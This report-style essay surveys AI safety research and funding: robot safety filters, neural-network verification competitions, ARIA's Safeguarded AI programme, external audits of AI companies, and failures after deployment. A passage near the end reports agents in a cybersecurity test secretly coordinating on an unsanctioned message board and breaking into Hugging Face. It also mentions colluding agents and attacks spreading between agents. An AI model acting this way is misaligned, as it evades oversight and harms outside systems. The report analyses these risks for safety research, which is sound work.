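Wilkinson and colleagues' barrier filter used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to map the space around the robot arm. Its safety guarantee holds only if the map never shows an obstacle as smaller than it is. An object hidden behind another may not appear on the map at all, and an object that slips in the gripper can stick out further than the filter allows for. Both problems contributed to the collisions that still occurred in simulation.

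One remedy is to give the filter its own simple sensor. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the filter relied on a laser scanner, so the robot kept avoiding obstacles even when its position tracker failed. But a laser scanner that can measure the distance to a pan can't detect whether the oil in it is about to catch fire.

Some dangers are also very brief. Fan and colleagues found that excessive contact force typically lasted only one control step on tabletop tasks. The glass may already be broken by the time a monitor detects the force, so the filter has to predict the impact.

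*Many dimensions.* A reachability calculation traditionally divides each quantity into a grid. With 100 values each for position and speed, the robot facing the wall has 10,000 possible states. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, so the same method would give it 10²⁸ states. No computer can check that many one by one, so engineers have to simplify the problem or learn an approximation.

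Computation can be slow even in three dimensions. With a grid spacing of 3 cm, the filter from Wilkinson and colleagues needed 6.5 milliseconds to update its safety margin and choose an action. At 1 cm it needed 262 milliseconds, and at 0.5 cm about two seconds, by which time a moving person would have changed position. They cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds by using a coarse grid for the whole workspace and a fine one around the task.

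The *Assured Autonomy* page from DARPA, the US defence research agency, points out that current assurance methods assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. If a system keeps learning, a separate filter helps because it can restrain the changing policy without relying on how the policy works.

The problem returns if the system also updates the model that the filter relies on. *Safe Learning in Robotics* describes methods that learn a machine's uncertain behaviour to improve its performance safely. Suppose the robot near the wall drives on smooth floors for a month and lowers its estimate of the speed error from 20% to 5%. The filter would then allow about 0.95 m/s instead of 0.83 m/s, but the lower limit might still be the right one on a wet floor.

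Some safety conditions are stated in words, such as "Don't put anything heavy on the cake", rather than as a distance, so someone or something has to judge whether a robot has broken them. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models to judge 500 images of a robot at work, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate model spotted only 56.4% of the violations, and two models spotted none. Another caught 85.6% but raised a false alarm on nearly two thirds of the safe images. A filter that relied on these judgements would either miss many violations or keep stopping the robot when nothing was wrong.

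In tests that steered the robot towards a forbidden object, the collision rate rose from 26% for objects in the filter's training to 52% for unfamiliar ones. Instructions can also be ambiguous. If an instruction mentions a cube but the table has only cylinders, it is unclear whether the robot should pick the closest match or refuse to move.

AI agents that act through software also need checks while they run. This is one of Casper and Mindermann's ten principles for managing the risks of such agents.

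### Who has funded the work?

The US government has funded two programmes aimed directly at these problems. DARPA (2017) launched Assured Autonomy to make learned systems such as driverless vehicles and drones more predictable. Its central idea was continual assurance, in which engineers make a provisional safety case at the design stage, then keep checking and updating it as the system and its surroundings change. The research institute SRI received $2.02 million for its part, according to SRI's *ALES in Assured Autonomy*. Halfway through the programme's third year, DARPA (2020) still described formal safety assurance as lagging behind the technology and holding back its use in defence.

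The second programme came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards, covering generative AI as well as autonomous machines, and Cooper (2024) reported that they went to 11 projects. The projects received about $1 million each on average, and together about a fifteenth of what Coefficient Giving later promised to Resolution.

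NSF has since archived the call. The closest replacement is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF run together, but it has different aims. NSF's *AI Forge* page lists three subjects: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) drew on a workshop with eight leading AI companies, so "control" here probably means overseeing advanced models more than steering machines. Robustness research could still help robots that rely on cameras, and DARPA wants AI that is more predictable in high-stakes settings. But research on a new safety filter for a chemical plant would have suited either of the older programmes better.

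AI Forge is also at an early stage. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page shows 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

### Is the whole area short of money?

Research on keeping learning systems within safe limits is probably not under-funded, at least on present evidence. The two older programmes were small, but they were never the field's main source of funding. Control engineering has its own departments, conferences and industrial sponsors, and money for safety is often part of a larger project on aircraft, cars or robots. The Dow Chemical Company, for example, paid for the research by Wilkinson and colleagues. When a machine has a good mathematical model and a sensor can measure the danger, engineers already have several workable methods. A factory that doesn't use them may need better engineering or stricter rules more than new research.

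The case for extra funding is stronger for research on general-purpose robot models. Guarantees are weakest for these models because they work from images, take instructions in words and meet situations that nobody planned for. This research also falls outside the main focus of two groups of funders. AI safety philanthropies mostly support work on language models, while the traditional backers of control engineering tend to want a solution for a particular machine.

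This gap may be closing. Most of the experiments on robot models described here were done between June and September 2026, so researchers have noticed the problem. Nearly all of them relied mainly on simulation, though, where runs are inexpensive and mistakes cause no physical damage.

Extra money would do the most good in physical trials, which are slow, expensive and hard for a university group to run alone. Researchers need about 300 independent runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that a robot collides in fewer than 1% of runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs, or roughly 5,000 hours of robot time at ten minutes a run. They would have to start again after any update that changed how the robot behaves.

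## What can be verified about a learned system, and by whom?

Thousands of trials of a robot cover only some of the situations it could meet. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody thought to try. Researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks and for some of the ordinary software around large ones. They can't yet prove anything as broad as "this language model will not mislead its users". Outsiders can prove even less, because the methods require a network's weights, which the companies that own the leading models rarely share.

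### Testing and proof

A neural network takes in numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic and gives out other numbers. Training sets its parameters, which are mostly the multipliers in that arithmetic. To verify a network f, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a condition on the outputs, then tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) meets the condition

For an image classifier, X might contain every version of one photo in which each colour value differs from the original by at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 255. The condition might be that the classifier gives all these versions the same label. Researchers call this property local robustness. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and so about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ such versions. A proof covers all of them, whereas testers can try only a few million.

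Testing can easily miss a rare failure. Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU is a common building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The claim that y never exceeds 0.99 is false, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 give y = 1. But y exceeds 0.99 for only about one random pair of inputs in 10,000, so 1,000 random tests would have a 90% chance of finding no counterexample.

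A tester can do better by repeatedly making small changes to the inputs that raise y, which would soon expose the failure here. In a large network, such a search can still miss a failure.

### Bounding the layers and splitting the cases

The largest value y can actually take is 1. The simplest way to look for a proof is to work out a range for each layer from the range of the layer before:

1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1.
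2. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2.

This proves that y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose. The calculation allows both ReLU outputs to equal 1 at once, which can't happen because one needs x₁ to be larger and the other needs x₂ to be larger.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack in the bound. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y ≤ 1 always holds.

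Most leading tools tighten the bounds before they try splitting. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which is a straight line. If z is x₁ − x₂, the two ReLU outputs add up to at most (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1. This bound is tighter than the one from plain ranges because it accounts for both outputs depending on the same inputs. The lines make splitting unnecessary in this network, but in deeper ones the gaps between the lines and the true values build up from layer to layer.

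Each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative doubles the number of cases, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. To avoid going through them all, a verification tool calculates new bounds after each split, drops the cases it has proved and splits only the rest. It stops when it has proved every case, found an input that breaks the property or run out of time.

### The 2026 verification competition

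Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

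The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups, including these:

| What the network does | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools tried to prove | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts sentences put to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its class | 1,080 |
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys up to ten rules | 186 |
| Labels images, using a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label | 200 |
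| Predicts how electricity will flow through a grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | The prediction roughly respects physical and safety limits | 69 |
| Labels images, using the older VGG-16 design | 138 million | 150,000 | Changing one or more pixels doesn't change the label | 18 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The previous year's competition had only 16 groups of problems in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), so a change in the share solved between the two years would be poor evidence of progress.

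The 94% also depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third involve the tiny sentence classifiers, while about one in 200 involves the largest network. The teams that enter the competition vote on which groups of problems belong in the main track, which may favour problems their tools can handle. But the people who proposed some of the image problems had removed the easy ones.

Proving a property is much harder than finding a failure. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately used only straight-line bounds and a standard search for counterexamples, with no splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It got results in fewer groups of problems than the winner, so these percentages somewhat understate how well the simple methods work where they apply.

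Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate. One classifier in the competition was trained to sort small photos into ten categories and withstand changes of up to 2 in each colour value. It labelled 83.5% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was correct and robust for 66.0%. A similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 labelled 57.2% correctly, and the tool could prove this for 35.5%. With up to 1,000 seconds for each photo, the tool couldn't settle about 5% of 60,000 problems on six such networks.

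Verification tools have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the tool in fourth place gave 94 such answers. Many tools also ignore rounding in computer arithmetic, so a property they verify could fail by a small margin on a real chip. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

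### From competition networks to language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, a Chinese language model from 2025 that anyone can download, has about a trillion, or roughly 7,000 times as many. Developers rarely publish the sizes of the leading closed models.

Language models are transformers, a design that is particularly hard to verify. The competition's main transformer problems used networks of two or three layers, which the α,β-CROWN team had shrunk to make them manageable. Kimi K2 is about 13 million times larger. Faster chips alone are unlikely to close that gap, since the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the network's size.

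Even with unlimited computing power, an engineer would need a precise specification, which is hard to write for a chatbot. It is also hard to define the set of ways a user might ask for something dangerous.

The sentence problems are the part of the competition closest to chatbots. In some of the sentences, a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and in others, a user asks for medical advice. The researchers who built the test reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained all the versions, and the tools tried to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

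Such a classifier could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. But the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so it offers no guarantee for a rewording that falls outside the box.

Some tools offer a compromise, a statistical guarantee that applies to most inputs of a given kind. Ladner and colleagues describe one such method that scales better to large networks. A statistical guarantee may be good enough for random sensor noise, but an attacker will look for the inputs it leaves out.

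### Verifying what surrounds the model

Engineers can avoid the problem of size by proving something about the software between a model and the outside world. Suppose a company lets an AI agent work on its files but wants to stop it sending more than L megabytes a day. All outgoing data passes through a small program that keeps a running total, c, which starts each day at zero. When the agent tries to send s megabytes, the program checks whether c + s ≤ L. If so, it sends the data and adds s to c; otherwise, it refuses.

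The total is within the limit at the start of the day, and no step can take it over, so it stays within the limit all day. This proof doesn't depend on the agent, so it holds for a model with a trillion parameters, after every update, and even if the model is trying to get round the limit, provided the data has no other way out.

The same approach works for permissions. Gekker and colleagues want detailed rules for what an agent may access or change, with a record that people can audit. A company could then prove, for example, that no sequence of requests lets a customer-service agent change a bank balance without a manager's approval.

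A model's plans could also be verified. A model might propose a schedule for a power grid, and a separate program would check it against a mathematical description of the grid before anyone acted on it. Finding a good schedule may take a huge search, but checking one can be quick. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* applies this idea to learned controllers too. An AI system would do the hard work of finding a certificate, a compact mathematical object that guarantees the controller is safe, and a small trusted program would check it.

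In HACMS, a DARPA programme, professional hackers spent long periods trying to break into vehicles, including a manned helicopter, that used formally verified components. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood the attacks. But verification was expensive, because the work needed for a proof grew quickly with the size of the software.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA is spending £59 million on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. That is more than twice the size of the UK's Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027.

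ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Part of the budget was for a team to train specialised AI models to use the programme's mathematical tools.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled that part just before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, to building open-source tools that any AI model could use.

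The programme's goals also changed. Ammann, now its director, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send data over the open internet.

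The tools are designed for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. One planned component is a database that can reject any new claim submitted without a valid proof, so that agents can build on each other's work without needing to trust each other. Other teams are developing a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical machinery and chance, as well as ways for people to review what the agents produce.

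ARIA's change of direction is useful evidence for other funders. An area can look neglected because few people fund it now, even though AI companies are about to solve much of the problem for their own reasons. Dalrymple concluded that this was true of training AI to write proofs, and events in 2026 have largely supported him.

### What happens when AI writes the proofs

AI agents can now write very long computer-checked proofs in weeks. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced one for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents wrote it in 24 days under the direction of Axiom's staff. A month earlier, Anthropic had published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher's direction.

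AI is also making verification tools easier to build. Stanley Bak and a colleague at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent to build vibecheck in two months. The tool came second in the 2026 competition and settled 92% of the main problems with no recorded wrong answers. Bak has worked on verification for years and helps to organise the competition, so this doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

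Software may remain more expensive to verify than these theorems. Mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorems state, and the agents had human proofs to work from. A company that wants to verify its payment system has to decide what the system should do, and may change that decision every month.

Suppose a project needs two months to write and review a specification and eight months to prove that the software meets it. If AI cuts the proof time by 95%, the whole project takes 2.4 months instead of ten, and the specification takes up 83% of that time. Cutting the proof time by another 95% would save less than two weeks.

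AI-written proofs don't remove the main obstacle to verifying language models. A proof that a trillion-parameter model behaves well might be impossibly long, or might not exist because the model sometimes misbehaves. For now, AI-written proofs are likely to save the most effort in verifying the software, permissions and plans around models. Experts' doubts about formal verification in early 2025 may still be right for the models themselves, but they are out of date for the surrounding software.

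### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to formal verification is that a proof shows only that a system meets its specification under an assumed description of the world. Specifications are easy to get wrong even for simple programs. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs might well find a shortcut like this.

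One set of the competition's problems, about cameras on indoor robots, shows how narrow a specification can be. The tools try to prove that a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, in some cases by a hundredth of a millimetre. The camera moves much further than that whenever the robot drives over the edge of a carpet.

The description of the world can be wrong too. Another problem is to prove that a drone's controller is stable, but the proof uses a small neural network that imitates the motion of a real drone. In a third, the controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The tools can't consider every possible image, so an image generator replaces the camera. It produces each image from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce,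 so it leaves out snow if the generator never draws it.

Supporters of formal verification reply that testers also have to decide what counts as a failure and which conditions to try, and that they often leave these choices unstated. Writing a specification, they argue, at least lets other people see and criticise the assumptions.

Ammann accepts that trust shifts to the specifications and assumptions, and sees this as a reason to concentrate human effort there. Instead of reading a million lines of AI-written code, a reviewer would only have to read the much shorter statement of what it must do. Her programme is funding tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. It is also studying how the people affected by a system could help decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a mathematician can't settle alone.

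Engineers can also check a proof's assumptions while the system is running. If a grid stops behaving as described in the proof, a monitor can raise an alarm or switch to a backup controller, much as a safety filter does for a robot. This works only if the sensors can detect the mismatch in time.

The objection is weakest where engineers built the thing they are describing, such as a programming language, which has written rules, or a data limit, which is a number. It is stronger for a drone in gusty wind, and strongest for a chatbot talking to a distressed teenager, because nobody has a mathematical description of the teenager. ARIA's decision to start with cybersecurity is therefore sensible, but the programme's early successes may be weak evidence about the harder cases.

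### Checking someone else's system

A developer that proves something about its own model still has to convince other people. In the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) distinguished between checking a system you control and checking one that somebody else controls. An owner can examine its own system freely, which Trager compares to asking it, "What were you doing last night?" An outsider faces the same technical problems and also has to consider whether the owner is showing the real system and the whole record.

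Trager thinks external verification matters partly because better safety methods may not make AI much safer on their own. Suppose a developer tests each model for a month and accepts the remaining 2% risk of a serious failure. A new method would let it either halve the risk with the same month of testing or keep the risk at 2% with two weeks of testing. A developer in a race might choose the two weeks. If rivals could check each other's testing, they could agree to test for the full month and reduce the risk to 1%.

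This argument is theoretical, and Trager gives no estimate of how often developers trade safety gains for speed. But if they often do, some of the benefit of other safety research depends on external verification.

What an outsider can establish depends on the kind of access:

| What the developer provides | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| A written report | What the developer chose to disclose |
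| The ability to send prompts to the model | How the model responds to those prompts |
| The model's parameters | How the model works internally, as far as current methods allow, and proofs if the model is small enough |
| A signed record from the hardware | Which model ran on a particular chip |

Someone who can only send prompts can test a model but can't compute bounds on its layers, because that calculation needs the parameters. Developers have good reason to withhold the parameters, since a thief could use them to run the model. Secure access avoids this problem by running the auditor's programs on the developer's computers, or on a neutral party's, and releasing only the results. The developer needs to check that the parameters stay inside, and the auditor needs to check that the model inside is the real one.

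Hardware can help an auditor check that a chip is running the model they tested. A chip with suitable security features can calculate a short code, called a fingerprint, from the model it has loaded. The fingerprint changes if even one parameter changes. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. If the fingerprint matches that of the tested model, the auditor has good evidence that the chip is running the same model.

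The signature doesn't show that the model is safe, or that the developer isn't running a different one on other chips. It also proves little if someone can extract the key. Chipmakers already sell some of the necessary technology to customers who want to keep their data private in the cloud.

Ammann raises a similar problem with proofs. A regulator that receives a proof from a company needs to know that it applies to the system in use and not to another version. She suggests adapting several existing techniques, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A company might one day use them to prove that its model passed a test without revealing the model, but they currently require far too much computing for the largest models.

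Trager suggests that cloud companies could also act as go-betweens for regulators, as banks do when they report suspicious payments. They can see how much computing a customer uses, which could reveal an undeclared training run even if the customer's data stays private.

### Six companies and their auditors

External checking is about to become more common in the US. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. This follows an accord they signed with President Trump in September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

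The White House announced the dates on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

An auditor who starts on 31 December could spend a month without agreed minimum standards to audit against. The companies will write the standards, so six auditors may each check something different. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

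The auditors' task is also vague. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that they will "monitor model safety". The internal controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording would cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, but probably not a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

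The bigger problem is that auditors may not be independent. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay them, so an auditor who is too critical could lose the contract. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors follow public standards, and regulators can punish them for bad work. AI auditing doesn't yet have an equivalent system. Gekker and colleagues' panel ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, although some of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells such audits.

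The audits could still be valuable, because an auditor with access to unreleased models and internal records could find problems that no outside researcher would see. How much the public learns will depend on what access the auditors get, who chooses the tests and whether anyone publishes the results.

### Which of these tasks lack money?

Using AI to write proofs probably doesn't need much help from safety funders. AI companies are already paying for it, which is why ARIA withdrew £18 million from closely related work. Verified cybersecurity software isn't obviously short of money in Britain either. In May 2026 ARIA still had funds left for applications, and its cybersecurity call is open.

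Research on verifying neural networks could benefit from small, practical grants. The competition's organisers say that running every tool in the cloud has become expensive, and two companies covered the computing costs in 2026. Yet even if all 13 tools had used the full time allowed on every problem, they would have needed about 1,900 hours, which at $5 an hour would cost less than $10,000, not counting trial runs. A somewhat larger grant could pay for independent proof checkers and for harder problems drawn from real products. A very large programme is harder to justify, because extra money won't soon make these methods work on language models.

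Specifications deserve more funding because they will take up a growing share of the cost as proofs get cheaper, and writing them requires engineers, lawyers and the people who will live with the results. ARIA has already committed its budget for tools in this area, and the programme ends in 2027. Ammann lists the upkeep of the programme's open-source tools after that date as an unsolved problem. If nobody takes over, hospitals and grid operators could be left with unmaintained software.

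External verification has the strongest case for new public money, although nobody has measured the shortfall. The six companies will pay for audits of their own models. They have less reason to pay for shared test methods, secure facilities that any qualified auditor could use, or hardware records that a rival or a foreign government would trust. The people who need to rely on the results should have a say in the design of all three, which is difficult if the audited companies provide all the money.

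## What goes unstudied once AI systems are in use?

After a developer finishes testing an AI system, its adopters make many of the choices that determine whether it is safe. A bank that rents a language model writes its own instructions for it, connects it to customer records and gives it tools, such as one that issues refunds. The bank may also let the model interact with other companies' agents. Twenty optional tools can be combined in more than a million ways, and each adopter adds its own data and instructions, so no developer could test every arrangement in advance.

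Strauss and colleagues point out that many protections in a consumer product such as ChatGPT may be missing when another company connects to the same model through a programming interface. That company has to add its own protections, and there is almost no published research on how many companies do so or how well.

Agents also change with use. They save notes and take in outside information, so after a few months an agent may no longer behave as it did when the adopter approved it. In their companion report on agents, Casper and Mindermann therefore recommend continuous checks that don't rely on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

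Developers can build tests from real conversations, but these tests mostly cover failures researchers already know about, and the next model has probably seen the questions in training. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a paper on how well countries can cope with AI risks, describes AI evaluations as having limited power to predict risk. Tests before release are still useful for finding dangerous abilities, because a model that can help make a nerve agent when tested can probably do so in use. But they are a poor guide to how often a system will fail in a particular hospital or bank.

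### Failures in hospitals and banks

Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a tool that warned doctors when a patient was likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

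One of the sepsis alert tool's inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics. In old records this was an excellent sign of sepsis, because doctors had often prescribed them to treat it. On a ward, it was little help until a doctor suspected sepsis. Finding the problem required only hospital records of which patients had developed sepsis and when the tool had raised an alert, not new theory.

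The American trading firm Knight Capital used software whose rules people had written by hand. On 1 August 2012, the firm sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had not copied a new program to one of eight servers, where an old, unused function ran instead.

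Testing the new program by itself wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because it was in the installation. Banks could make the same mistake when they install a learned system. But the Knight Capital case doesn't show how often such systems misjudge a borrower or a trade, and few of the papers that Strauss and colleagues counted concern finance.

Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits as an early sign of where research is needed. For example, people have sued over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But victims can only sue once they know an AI system was involved. Someone who is refused a loan because of a faulty score may never learn this, so lawsuits will miss some of the failures that matter most.

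A funded project could run a sepsis warning tool in several hospitals, record its predictions without showing them to doctors, and compare them with later diagnoses. Researchers would need roughly 340 sepsis cases to estimate the tool's miss rate to within about five percentage points. If one admission in 20 involves sepsis, that means about 6,800 admissions. The project would produce error rates for each hospital and a test that other hospitals could repeat. A developer can't do this alone because it doesn't know what happened to the patients.

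Banks have a harder problem because they can see which borrowers failed to repay, but never find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. A bank could approve a small random sample of applicants that its model would reject and track whether they repay. This would show how often the model's rejections are wrong, which the bank can't learn from its old records. The bank would have to accept some bad loans, and the researchers would need to make sure the loans didn't leave borrowers worse off.

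### When many agents interact

Agents that each behave sensibly can still fail as a group. Suppose ten hospitals use AI agents to order gloves from the same supplier. Each hospital uses 60 boxes a week, and the supplier receives 600 boxes a week and keeps 1,000 in stock. Each agent follows the reasonable rule of doubling its order if the supplier's stock falls below 500.

One week the supplier doesn't receive its delivery, and its stock drops to 400 boxes. All ten agents double their orders, to 1,200 boxes in total, but the supplier has only 1,000 even after the next delivery. If they had ordered as usual, every hospital would have had enough gloves and the supplier would have had 400 boxes left. A developer who tested one of these agents alongside nine ordinary buyers would have seen orders for 660 boxes and no shortage.

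Agents can collude, for instance by keeping prices high, or work against each other. Casper and Mindermann also describe tests at Microsoft in which problems appeared only when agents interacted in a network. False information grew as agents passed it on, and attacks travelled along chains of agents that didn't notice them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated their behaviour together with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found an unsanctioned message board and used it to coordinate over several days. According to a repost of METR's findings, *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de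 OpenAI/Hugging Face*, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents later joined the attack.

About 500 agents took no part in the attack. An investigator who read only one randomly chosen agent's record would have had a roughly 40% chance of picking one of these, and could have missed how serious the problem was. The investigation is good evidence that nominally isolated agents may still act together.

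The investigation at OpenAI is weaker evidence about the wider economy. Three investigators spent six days there and concentrated on one week of activity. All the agents belonged to one company and were taking the same test, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. A retailer's agent and a supplier's agent have partly opposed goals, and may fail in different ways from the agents studied.

The largest dedicated fund described here for such problems offers up to $10 million. Its backers are Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google's charity, Google.org. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four subjects:

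- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- how the abilities and failures of a group emerge from its members
- the systems that agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments
- ways to monitor and control large numbers of agents after release

The fund described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is mainly for research on agents that belong to different organisations. Applicants could request a small grant of up to $300,000 or a large one of between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years of work. If every grant were the maximum size, the fund would cover ten large projects or 33 small ones. Applications closed in August 2026, and the funders expected to choose the winners in the autumn.

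Reviewers consider scientific quality, the team, the budget, and whether there is a clear reason companies are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. Companies can join a project but can't lead one, which keeps the money out of ordinary product development while letting researchers work with businesses that use agents.

The fund is one-sixteenth the size of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution. It's a reasonable start for a young subject, but probably too little for many large trials with real businesses. The three papers that inspired the call also came from its backers, so research on a danger that none of them had described might have trouble getting funded.

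A good project would build a shared marketplace where researchers could test agents from different companies together before those agents met in real use. It would produce reusable software, a list of conditions under which groups of agents fail, and warning signs that an operator could watch for. Adopters would need to supply realistic order histories and the rules their agents follow, because otherwise the test market might not resemble any real one.

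Companies may be reluctant to test their agents together, because an agent's instructions can reveal how much its owner is willing to pay. A neutral laboratory could host the agents without showing one company's instructions to another. Casper and Mindermann note that commercial secrecy already complicates joint tests of this kind.

### Which safeguards for agents are ready to use?

Adopters can make agents a good deal safer with existing methods. The companion report sets out ten principles and the practices behind them, some much better developed than others.

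| Practice | What companies can already do | What still needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Give an agent only the access its current task needs, and run it in an isolated environment | How to deal with risky outside tools and mistakes in how people connect them |
| Identify agents | Issue separate credentials to each agent | How to get agents from many companies to follow common rules |
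| Stop an agent | Put the off switch outside the agent's control | How to reverse its effects reliably across several systems |
| Ask for human approval | Make the agent pause before a high-stakes action | How to stop people approving requests without reading them |
| Explain decisions | Record the agent's plans and use of tools | How to tell when its stated reasons differ from its real ones |
| Manage groups of agents | Cap their number and how far they can delegate work | How to detect failures that build up across different companies |

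Limiting an AI system's permissions is among the most mature practices. Governments in several countries recommend it, developers and cloud companies have built tools for it, and engineers have long used the same idea to secure ordinary software. An adopter that gives a customer-service agent full access to its payment system has little excuse to wait for more research before restricting that access.

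Human approval, for example, is easy to install but may not work well. If an agent asks for permission 200 times a day, its supervisor will probably start clicking "yes" automatically. Both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified this weakness. The agent could ask only about actions that are risky or hard to undo, but someone would then have to decide which ones those are.

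Casper and Mindermann drew partly on companies' own documents. When several companies describe the same safeguard, their documents show that they agree on what to do, but are weaker evidence that they do it consistently or that it prevents harm. The companion report also leaves out agents that pursue the wrong goals while working exactly as their engineers built them.

Data from real use can settle some of these questions. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved actions automatically more often than new users, but also interrupted the agents more often. Someone who counted only approvals might have concluded that experienced users were becoming careless. Casper and Mindermann prioritize this kind of research, including studies of when safety practices still work under everyday conditions.

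### Who holds the evidence from real use?

Developers usually hold the best records of how people use their chatbots, including conversations, reports of safety incidents and internal measures of performance. Outside researchers mostly have to rely on incidents reported in the press or on limited public collections of conversations.

Adopters have another part of the evidence, such as whether a hospital's patient recovered or whether a shop's AI agent sent the right goods. If an adopter runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer may see nothing of how it is used. Even Anthropic's Clio, a privacy-protecting tool for studying conversations, covered only users of the company's app when Strauss and colleagues described it, and left out business customers who connected their own products to the model.

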